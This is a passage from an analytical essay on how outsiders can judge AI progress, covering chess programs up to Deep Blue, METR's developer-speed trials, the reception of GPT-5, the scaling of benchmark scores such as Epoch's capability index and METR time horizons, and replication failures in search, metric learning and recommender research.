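In a newsgroup post, *Fischer vs. MIT's Greenblatt program, 1978*, Hyatt (1999) put Mac Hack at about 1500, the level of an average tournament player. He dated the first program of expert strength (a rating of at least 2000) to the late 1970s. The world champion Garry Kasparov was rated about 2800 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. If we treat Deep Blue as his equal, the best programs gained 1,300 points between 1967 and 1997, or about 43 a year. At a constant rate, they would have reached 2000 in 1978, which agrees with Hyatt.

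Katja Grace used fuller data in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) and found that chess programs had improved by around 50 rating points a year over four decades, fairly smoothly for most of that time. Her estimates are very noisy, but they are consistent with faster hardware accounting for about half the gain. My straight line is cruder, since American and international ratings differ somewhat and Deep Blue played Kasparov only a few times. But it shows how steady progress would have looked to someone who watched only matches against the champion.

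| Year | Points below the champion, if progress was steady | Expected score in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,300 | 0.06 |
| 1977 | 867 | 0.7 |
| 1987 | 433 | 8 |
| 1997 | 0 | 50 |

The program gains the same number of points each decade, but the champion wins nearly every game for the first twenty years, and then the gain becomes visible all at once.

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov surprised people in the field too. In February 1996, Kasparov beat an earlier version of the machine by 4 points to 2. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he then told his students computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. Deep Blue won the next match by 3½ to 2½. It scored only one and a half points more over six games than it had in 1996, which changed the winner but is a poor measure of how much the machine had improved.

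Dreyfus made a different mistake in 1972, when he looked again at Mac Hack, the chess program that had beaten him. It had lost every tournament game for two years, and he thought it had reached saturation. He may have been right about Mac Hack, but one program can stop improving while others overtake it, and a program of expert strength appeared within the decade.

Papert thought that Greenblatt's lasting contribution could not be seen in the games. Greenblatt had designed his program so that the programmers could easily understand and change it, and he used a set of tools for editing programs and finding errors. Papert thought onlookers mistake this kind of technical work for stagnation, but in chess they could wait and see from the ratings whether it led to stronger play.

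### What Dreyfus had claimed

The day after Deep Blue's victory, Dreyfus appeared on live television with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who accused sceptics of preparing to move the goalposts. Dreyfus replied that he had put up with 35 years of people claiming he had said computers could never play chess. He said he had called chess a formal game from the beginning, and that computers could in principle play it at championship level.

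Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, checked this against what he had written. In 1965 he had indeed said that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and recognised that chess is such a problem. But he also listed chess among "uncomputable games", because he saw no practical way for a program to search it well.

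Dreyfus's reply on television accurately described what he thought possible in principle, but it made his practical forecast look better than it was. In the summary of his 1965 paper, he predicted that significant developments in activities like chess would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, but Deep Blue was a digital computer. It also had a store of 700,000 grandmaster games, which Martin and Williams think Dreyfus had not anticipated. If a position had come up before, the machine could favour the moves that had worked, sometimes without searching at all.

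Technical claims can change as people repeat them, so anyone who relies on a second-hand account should find the original claim before arguing from it. Dreyfus had some reason to complain about the press. He had reported that one program lost to one ten-year-old, but by 1997 a news story had him asserting that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. A claim can also change between colleagues. Dreyfus wrote ambiguously that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves", and Huston Smith, another professor at MIT, repeated this as though twenty were normal. Papert calculated that even with only five legal moves at each turn, there are about 95 trillion sequences of that length, so a computer checking one per microsecond would take three years over a single move.

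### Developers' impressions and the clock

People who use a technology every day can also misjudge it. In a trial published in July 2025, METR compared how experienced programmers thought AI affected their speed with how long they actually took.

METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for about five years on average. The developers proposed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most of them worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Without random assignment, developers would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and the two sets of tasks would not have been comparable.

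Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but AI had actually increased it by 19%. METR also asked outside experts for predictions. Economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and machine learning specialists expected 38%.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few developers. METR's confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so a slowdown is fairly well supported but could have been very small. The developers' impression falls well outside this range. Perhaps waiting for a program to write code feels easier than writing it, and people mistake the saved effort for saved time.

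The trial covered only expert developers working on code they knew very well with AI tools from early 2025. Someone writing a small program in an unfamiliar language might have gained a lot from the same tools. The trial also measured how useful AI was at only one point in time, so by itself it can't show how quickly AI was improving.

Repeating the trial could have shown this, and METR began a repeat in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that for developers returning from the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

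By then the experiment had become less reliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the measured time saving is probably too small. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were weak evidence of how much, and it began redesigning the experiment.

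The returning developers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving, and the missing tasks make it more likely that the improvement was real, though some of it may have come from developers learning to use the tools. Their refusal to do those tasks without AI is in one way better evidence than their estimates of time saved, because they gave up paid work by refusing. It shows that they strongly preferred to work with AI, but they might have preferred it even if it saved them little time.

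### Why GPT-5 looked like a failure

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many people who tried it were disappointed, even though the best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising faster than before. Users compare a new model with the one they used last week rather than looking at an index.

That comparison made the step look small. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, written before GPT-5 came out, points out that nearly three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, but OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 only about three and a half months after its predecessor. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, among others. Suppose a model improves by 30 points on some scale over two and a half years. A company that releases one model at the end gives its users a jump of 30 points, while a company that releases six, evenly spaced,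 gives them six jumps of five. Progress is equally fast in both cases, but only the first company's users will be astonished, so to judge progress since GPT-4, one has to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4.

Most users also set tasks that are too easy to tell strong models apart. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for emails and simple facts, and the old model gets 95% right and the new one 97%. By the usual statistical standards, they would need to try about 1,500 requests on each model to detect the difference reliably. With hard problems on which success rose from 20% to 50%, about 40 per model would be enough.

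Obsolete gives examples of gains that casual users would miss. The best score on a test of fixing bugs in real software rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, and AI went from barely beating chance on graduate-level science questions to outscoring experts. OpenAI announced o3, which set several of these records, on December 20, 2024. The next day, The New York Times, Wired, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg carried headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing.

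The same article also shows that bad evidence can make an outsider overestimate a field's progress as easily as an unlucky demonstration can make them underestimate it. It cites a study of materials scientists that credited AI with 44% more discoveries. By May 2025, MIT had disowned the study after an internal review. The article's author had no way to check the data and relied on the university's reputation.

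When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT began choosing automatically whether to send each question to a quick model or to one that reasoned for longer. The part that made this choice broke down for much of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem far less intelligent. Papert's point about bugs applies here, and this time outsiders could test the excuse by asking the same questions again after the repair.

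Many users had also not been using the most advanced models. According to Altman, the share of ChatGPT's free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% before the launch to 7% shortly afterwards. Among Plus subscribers, it rose from 7% to 24%. So most people who had judged AI by the free version of ChatGPT had done so without using the models responsible for much of the recent progress.

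The disappointment with GPT-5 revealed that many people preferred the style of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn and then brought back for paying customers after users complained. These users were good judges of whether they liked talking to GPT-5, but most had not tested whether it could solve harder problems than GPT-4.

### The case for the outsider

Outsiders have reason not to leave the judgement entirely to researchers, who have careers, funding and sometimes shares at stake, and who spend their days with people who believe in the work. In November 1966, a year before Simon's chess deadline, Papert defended the prediction as a reasonable statement of what researchers considered a possible goal for the near future. In October 1968 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, wrote that machines could already play chess at championship level, when the best-known program played like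 an average tournament player. Outsiders could see from the tournament results that Michie was wrong, without understanding the code.

Missed deadlines like those Dreyfus collected are useful evidence for outsiders. If a group of researchers repeatedly expects results too early, a reader should allow more time for its next forecast. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had said, which is a reason to expect similar forecasts to run late, but not to expect them to fail. Dreyfus accepted part of this when he replied to a review of his book, writing in a letter that merely cataloguing AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible.

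Outsiders have to count the mistakes of pessimists as well as optimists. Adriaan de Groot, a chess master and psychologist, said in 1964 that he had little hope of substantial improvement in chess programs. In 1996, McDermott expected humans to remain superior at chess for many more years, and he was wrong within about fifteen months. Critics who collect only failed promises, or enthusiasts who collect only failed doubts, will conclude that researchers always err in one direction. To avoid this bias, observers need to choose the forecasters first and then score everything they predicted.

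Some outside indicators don't depend on researchers' opinions. Singh, Triulzi and Magee, in *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), estimated how fast nearly every patented technology improves without examining how any of them works. They sorted American patents into 1,757 groups of inventions that use similar knowledge to perform a similar function. They then measured how central each group's patents were in the citation network, meaning how often a patent lay on the chains of citations that connect earlier inventions with later ones. Earlier research on about 30 technologies had found that those with more central patents tended to improve faster in performance. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to estimate each group's rate of improvement.

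The estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8% a year, for a group of systems that exchange information over several channels. Most of the technologies estimated to improve faster than computer chips were based on software. An investor who knew nothing about engineering could have used these estimates to guess which of two technologies would improve faster, and would probably have guessed better than by watching demonstrations.

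The highest estimates are less trustworthy than the ordinary ones. The fastest of the technologies with measured rates improved by well under 100% a year, so an estimate of 228.8% extrapolates the relationship far beyond the data. The measured technologies also had usable performance records, which forgotten or failed technologies often lack.

A bigger limitation for claims of stagnation is that the method is better at comparing technologies than at detecting a recent change in one of them. It gives each technology one typical rate over a long period, so a field that advanced quickly for twenty years and stalled last spring would still get a high estimate. Citations also take years to build up. AI companies publish some of their methods without patenting them and keep others secret, so patents may be a poor guide to language models in particular.

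### When a surface observation carries weight

A success usually tells an outsider more than a failure. Deep Blue's victory showed that a digital computer could beat the world chess champion. A defeat would have shown only that this machine, with its current program and hardware, had not done so. But a success shows only what a machine did under particular conditions. Papert's robot could catch a thrown ball, which Papert said was possible because a ball is visually simple. Someone who saw the catch and expected the robot to find a cup on a crowded table would have made the same kind of mistake as Dreyfus, in the other direction.

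Failure is stronger evidence against a method when the usual excuses don't apply. The chess programs of 1960 were small projects that had played few games, so their losses were weak evidence. Machine translation had received ten years of well-funded work by 1966, when a committee compared its output with human translations and found no useful machine translation in prospect. A lack of money or a few bugs can hardly explain that, so an outsider could reasonably conclude that the methods of the time were not close to working, although the failure alone would not show why.

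An impression becomes much more useful if the observer repeats the same test. A person who wants to know whether chatbots are improving could write down 40 problems from their own work, including many that the current model fails, and give them to each new model under the same limits on time and cost. Someone who does not know which model wrote which answer should mark them. The observer should also keep the old answers, because people misremember how good the previous model was. This would not measure progress in AI as a whole, but it would be a better guide than launch-day reviews to whether chatbots are improving at the observer's work.

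## Choosing a scale for progress

Suppose three successive chatbots attempt the same 40 problems and solve 10, 20 and 28 of them. The newest is probably the best. Its gain of eight problems is smaller than the previous gain of ten, but this does not show that progress slowed, because the last eight may have been much harder.

An ordinal scale puts things in order, like the finishing places in a race, without measuring the gaps between them. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit is the same amount everywhere. A claim that a field is slowing or accelerating compares the gain in one period with the gain in another, which makes sense only on an interval scale. A claim that one system is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

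Most AI scores are safe to read only as rankings, and rankings alone can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. If three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 30, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores or taking their square roots keeps the models in the same order but changes the apparent pace. The squares are 100, 400 and 900, so progress seems to accelerate. The square roots are about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, so it seems to slow.

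### Steady progress that looks like a stall

A benchmark with scores from 0 to 100% compresses progress at both ends, since a model can't solve fewer than none of the tasks or more than all of them. Researchers often describe the relation between ability and score with a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. For a benchmark of difficulty 0, its simplest form is

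score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability))

In this example, ability rises by exactly one unit every year.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in points | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | | 95.3% |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 88.1% |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 11.9% |
| 6 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 4.7% |

The pace of progress is constant, but someone watching the scores would report acceleration up to year 3 and a slump after year 4. By year 6 the models have nearly saturated the benchmark, so the annual gain is less than a third of its peak, and a journalist could wrongly write that the field has stalled.

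Counting errors instead of successes removes much of the distortion at the top of the scale. When a score goes from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, the gain shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, but the errors halve both times. On the logistic curve, the two steps are almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.72 units. However, error rates don't correct the distortion at the bottom of the scale. In the table, errors fall by about 8% in the first year and by 60% in the last, so tracking only errors would make constant progress look like acceleration throughout.

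The right scale depends on what the score is for. A person correcting a 1,000-word machine transcript has 100 errors to fix at 90% accuracy, 50 at 95% and 25 at 97.5%, so the second improvement saves half as much work as the first. But if a job has 100 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, the same improvements in accuracy per step raise the chance of success from 0.003% to 0.6% to 8%, so the second improvement is worth far more than the first.

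### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, but then they can't compare new scores directly with old ones. A single benchmark could cover a huge range of difficulty instead, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that spreading a fixed number of questions over that range leaves only a few at each level, which makes the results noisy. The same number of questions of similar difficulty would separate models well, but only within a narrow range of ability.

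The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many benchmarks instead. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, which Epoch AI calls its capability. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model should score 50%. The slope *α* is the benchmark's discrimination, or how steeply scores rise as ability passes *D*. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* compares rating both models and benchmarks to chess, where puzzles can have ratings just as players do.

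The same gain in ability can look much larger on one benchmark than on another, depending on their discrimination, or slope. WeirdML (unusual machine learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A large jump in ARC-AGI score may therefore reflect a modest gain in ability.

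The formula can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose all slopes are 1 and a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. The logistic curve places it 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. A second model that took only the old benchmark and scored 50% is therefore 4 units behind a third that took only the new benchmark and scored 73%.

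Ho and colleagues built the original version from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible pairs. They estimated every ability, difficulty and slope together, bringing the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They used no release dates or computing budgets, so the frontier's roughly linear rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Epoch AI has since replaced this with a method that also estimates how uncertain each model's score is. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end reveal little about ability.

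The zero and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for Celsius. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the formula's predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark to 0, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that single values are meaningless by themselves, but it also claims that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

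### How METR turns human working time into a score

For the ECI, difficulty is something that statisticians infer from which models fail. METR measures it. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software, and METR records how long each task takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(log *h* − log *t*)))

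Here *t* is the time people need for a task, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *α* is 1, the odds of success are *h* divided by *t*. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that this is basically the ECI's formula, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. The ECI corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon. Adding a fixed amount to a logarithm multiplies the original number by a constant factor, so progress over the same years can appear as a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and as an exponential curve on METR's.

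The match did not have to come out that way, since the two organisations use different tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both kinds of score and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. On the ability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is just over halfway between the other two. The formula converts these scores into horizons of about 4, 30 and 180 minutes, which puts o1-mini only 15% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, its rule of thumb was that a gain equal to 5 points in today's units roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon.

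METR's own raw results show the same thing. Lewis found that the share of the tasks that models solve has risen in roughly straight lines, and that each additional 6 percentage points goes with about one doubling of the time horizon. Someone can therefore make the same test results look dramatic by plotting the time horizon in minutes, or calm by plotting the share of tasks solved.

### The case against any vertical axis

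Lewis also argues that neither chart measures AI capability, because no available measure has units that each represent the same amount of capability. For a score to indicate capability, it has to reflect how good a system is at the test, and being good at the test has to reflect what we care about. Both relationships can be approximate if we only want a ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. Measuring how much better requires both relationships to be almost exact, and they seldom are. For example, faster footballers tend to be better footballers, but running 10% faster doesn't make a player 10% better at football.

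The ECI's units depend on the logistic curve, which Epoch AI adopted by convention. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the benchmark scores equally well. Lewis accepts that this choice has little effect on the overall picture, and shows that the charts look much the same when each model's score is replaced with its rank. He worries more about the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. If a benchmark's slope is 1, going from 50% to 73% is as much progress on the ECI as going from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark tests coding or geography, but nobody has shown that these gains are equal.

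The assumption matters because people design new benchmarks to tell the latest models apart, so the tests change along with the models. Suppose ability is levelling off, while each new benchmark is only slightly harder than the last and covers a narrower range. If the curves also differ in shape, the fit may show a real slowdown as a straight line. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He suggests this may have produced some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the fitting procedure could have correctly accounted for the steeper slopes.

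Lewis illustrates his objection to time horizons with two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes were units of capability, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that the example is a little unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and horizons that long are uncertain. At an 80% success rate, the increase was only 40% as large as all the progress before it. But any quantity that keeps doubling eventually leads to the same conclusion.

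The example refutes the idea that each extra minute represents an equal amount of capability. It neither supports nor refutes the idea that each doubling does, which is how the ECI would treat doublings.

Six months before Lewis, Lizka Vaintrob made a related argument about ordinary benchmarks in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026). Most of them, she wrote, are miscellaneous collections of tasks with a rule for adding up the results, and whoever picks the tasks decides which advances will look large. FrontierMath's main set has 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. The new model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that happens to solve 60 similar problems. The percentage would be the same in both cases, so one has to look at the problems to tell which happened.

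### Whether natural units rescue the scale

Vaintrob makes an exception for measures whose units mean something outside the test, such as hours of work, the profits an AI agent earns, or how much faster people finish a job with AI. Lewis disagrees about hours, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty for them, so an exponential rise in time horizons could come from a steady rise in ability. A task's length also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers finished some tasks from maintaining its code about ten times faster than the people it had hired to do them for timing.

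That is a serious problem for the claim that AI can now do "two-hour tasks", but less of one for the shape of the curve. If everyone METR hired had worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long and the ratios between models would be the same. The shape would change only if the people who timed the long tasks differed in speed from those who timed the short ones.

Hours also get harder to interpret as tasks get longer. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether the time a task takes describes its difficulty well, and whether anyone could express the unusual productivity of Isaac Newton or James Watt as the time horizon of their minds. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager,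 or someone who works with no help at all. METR's results can't distinguish between the two because its tasks include no back-and-forth with a person.

Lewis prefers money, which he considers the least bad measure. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the model is. A reader's reply to his post agrees that revenue is a good number and adds that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years. The commenter presumably doesn't expect this to happen. Measuring progress in a natural unit such as money makes past growth easy to state, but it doesn't make it safe to assume that the growth will continue.

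Revenue is also an indirect sign of what the best systems can do, because sales can lag years behind improvements and competition can push prices down while quality rises. Revenue measures AI's value in a particular market and, like a benchmark, is only a rough proxy for whether research has stalled.

### What agreement between measures adds

Another reply to Lewis is that the measures agree. One commenter is fairly sure that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units. The 85% fit supports this, and it is better than the fit for most single benchmarks. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median accounted for 62% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

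Such agreement is good evidence that models differ along something like a single dimension of general ability, and that the ranking is roughly right. It is much weaker evidence that the units are equal. Epoch AI and METR both fit logistic curves and rely heavily on tasks that suit automatic marking, so their scales could agree because they are distorted in the same way. Vaintrob suspects for similar reasons that twenty benchmarks showing the same trend may provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

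The agreement is also imperfect. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If a company adds many coding tests to an index, models that are good at code will rise on it. Splitting a benchmark in two also doubles its weight in the index, even though the questions are the same.

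One way to test whether the ECI's units are equal is to compare them with people's impressions. Many people thought GPT-4 was a bigger advance on GPT-3 than GPT-5 was on GPT-4. Ho and colleagues' scale gave the opposite result, with the later step possibly twice as large. They suggested that the mismatch arose because users had seen many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and because there was little data on early models. Lewis thinks the intervals were artefacts of the statistical model. People tend to underrate an advance that arrives in small steps, so their impressions are poor grounds for rejecting the scale. But if neither impressions nor practical results can count against it, the claim that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale has very little content.

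The history of thermometers gives some hope that AI researchers can agree on a scale. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly unevenly, so early thermometers gave different readings between the points where their makers had matched them. Physicists improved theory and instruments together until they had a temperature scale that did not depend on any one liquid. Lewis doubts that AI researchers are close to this, because their measures give curves with different overall shapes. Another commenter remarks that even the settled temperature scale suits some purposes better than others. For people who build quantum computers, cooling by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature.

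Lewis is right that there is no general scale of AI capability on which to measure a rate of progress, but claims about rates can still be meaningful. For example, the claim that errors in medical transcripts halved in 2024 and again in 2025 has clear units and can be false. The mistake is to infer from a rate like that how fast AI in general is improving, since general improvement has no such units.

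### Comparisons that need no interval scale

Some claims of stagnation can be judged on any scale that ranks systems in the right order, whatever its units. If no new system beats the old record for three years, the frontier has stopped advancing. The claim that AI progress more or less stopped with GPT-5 fails even this weak test, because GPT-5 scored above o3 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and o3 scored above o1. Judging the milder claim that progress slowed requires a scale with equal units, so the ECI is reliable for this purpose only to the extent that its units are equal.

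People can also rank some gaps by size without measuring them. In Lewis's example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger. Similarly, a very large change in a technology's rate of progress could be obvious on every reasonable scale. Whether a small change appears, such as a third more or less progress than the year before, will usually depend on the scale chosen.

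Rescaling scores doesn't change their ranking, but changing the mix of tasks may. In December 2025, by Vaintrob's rough reading of the FrontierMath results, one of two Gemini 3 models solved more of the ordinary problems and the other solved more of the hardest, so which is better at mathematics depends on how much each kind of problem counts.

A reader can avoid much of the difficulty by measuring horizontal distances on the chart, in time, instead of vertical ones. Suppose that freely available models matched one level of the best commercial models after 12 months, and a later, higher level after 6. The lag has halved, and stretching the vertical axis can't change that because the lag is measured in months. The vertical scale also doesn't affect estimates of how much less computing power a given capability needs each year, since they hold the level of capability fixed. However, Lewis notes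 that a model that needs a tenth of the computing power to match an older one would not become ten times as capable if given as much as the older one.

### Levels fixed in advance

Zhou and colleagues first presented the General Scales framework in 2025. They defined in writing what a task must demand to belong at each level of an ability, such as reasoning or specialised knowledge, and rated every question against these definitions. A model's ability is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A reader who recommends the framework in a comment under Vaintrob's post likens it to taking an IQ test instead of a school exam.

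New results can shift the ECI scores of old models, because Epoch AI fits all the data together. Fixed definitions avoid this, since a question keeps its level however many new models arrive. They also produce a profile of separate abilities, so a model that is strong at code and weak at vision doesn't get one misleading average. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model on four abilities but still infers difficulty from results. It also includes human test-takers, and some tasks that are trivial for them are hard for AI, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent.

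Written levels give a steadier and more informative ranking, but they don't ensure that the step from level 2 to level 3 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Anyone who claims that progress in reasoning has slowed still has to argue separately for how the steps compare in size.

### Which scale for which question

| Question | Suitable scale | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new model better than the old one at this kind of task? | Score on one benchmark, well away from 0 and 100% | How much better, or whether progress is slowing |
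| How reliable has a system become at a task it mostly gets right? | Error rate | Early progress, when nearly every answer is wrong |
| How has the frontier moved over several years and many subjects? | ECI | Ratios such as "twice as capable", or practical value |
| How much self-contained work can AI do unaided? | Time horizon | Whether it can do a job that involves other people |
| Where is a model strong or weak? | Predefined ability scales | Whether one step up equals another |
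| Is one group of developers catching up with another? | Months between reaching the same level | Whether either group is slowing |
| What is AI worth to its users? | Revenue, prices or time saved | What the best systems could do before people adopt them |

Progress can speed up on one scale and slow down on another, so a claim about a change of pace is worth checking on more than one. If three models released a year apart had time horizons of 30, 60 and 110 minutes, the yearly gain would have grown from 30 minutes to 50, while the number of doublings per year fell from 1 to about 0.87. A manager deciding how much work to hand over to AI would care about the minutes, but a forecaster who had expected a doubling every year would be right to say that AI had fallen behind the forecast.

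## Checking that a reported gain or decline is real

A well-chosen scale does not help if the scores plotted on it are wrong. Published scores can rise for years in a field that is not improving, or level off while the systems keep getting better. Researchers have found examples of both by repeating other people's measurements.

### Gains that disappeared on retesting

Research on search engines seemed to be making steady progress in the 2000s. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) checked whether the reported gains had accumulated. They studied ad hoc retrieval, which means ranking the documents in a fixed collection by how well they match a new query. The evaluation programme TREC had published standard collections, along with human judgements of which documents were relevant and the scores of the first systems tested on each collection. Researchers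 could therefore have compared a method from 2008 with one from 1998, but few did.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a shorter account of the same survey by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, covers 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. For each paper, they recorded the score of the baseline, the existing method that researchers compare their own with, and the score of the improved version. Dozens of papers reported gains, many of them statistically significant, but the scores showed no upward trend. The baselines were often worse than the median system in the original test, and only a handful of experiments beat the best original system. Terrier, a free search program, scored higher on one collection than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

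Suppose one paper on search raises a score from 0.18 to 0.21, and three years later another paper uses a different method to raise the same score from 0.18 to 0.21. Both correctly report a gain of 17%. A reader who compounds the two gains will think search has improved by more than a third, although the second paper only matched the first.

A lack of room for improvement on the task could explain why nobody went far beyond the best systems of 1998, but not why so many new methods scored below them. The survey also found that scores rose on one of the TREC web tasks, so it could detect progress. Commercial search engines may have improved throughout the period, since their owners could learn from users' clicks, which the test collections didn't include.

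Lin (2018) complained that search researchers were still choosing convenient baselines nine years later. He preferred the custom in natural language processing, where each paper copies the table of earlier results and adds a row. This makes a weak baseline easier to spot, but later papers also copy any errors in the table.

That happened in metric learning, which trains a neural network to place pictures of similar things close together, so that a search with one photograph finds others like it. Papers claimed that new loss functions, the formulas that measure a network's mistakes during training, had more than doubled the accuracy of a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested that method and 13 others, most from 2016 to 2019. It used the same network and image processing for every method, ran 50 rounds of automatic search for each method's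 best settings, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

On photographs of birds, in one of the two setups tested, the 2006 method's top result was a match 68.1% of the time, slightly more often than for any of its successors. On cars it scored 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer method, and on products 73.1% against 76.2%. So the newer methods had brought some progress, but only three or four percentage points, and not on every dataset.

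The old methods had looked much worse because some of their published scores apparently came from a poor implementation in a 2016 paper. That implementation used only a small part of the information in each batch of images, and set one important parameter to 1 when the best value is around 0.1. Later papers kept citing the low scores. Some researchers also tested their new loss function on a better network than the one used for the older results. On the bird photographs, one such network scored 49% and its predecessor 41% before any metric learning, and a researcher could easily credit that difference to the new loss function. Image matching did improve when researchers adopted better networks, but the claim that better loss functions had caused most of the improvement did not hold up.

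Many papers on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, did not compare their methods with the strongest simple ones. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for recommendation. They asked the original researchers for any missing code or data and waited 30 days, but could reproduce the results of only seven papers. They then tuned simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, by trying 35 settings for each, and compared them with the seven neural methods. Six of the seven did not consistently beat the simple methods. The seventh did, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

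The worst case was a neural method tested on data from the review site Epinions. It put the right item among its five recommendations 42% of the time, while recommending the five most popular items to everybody succeeded 54% of the time. The original paper did not include this comparison.

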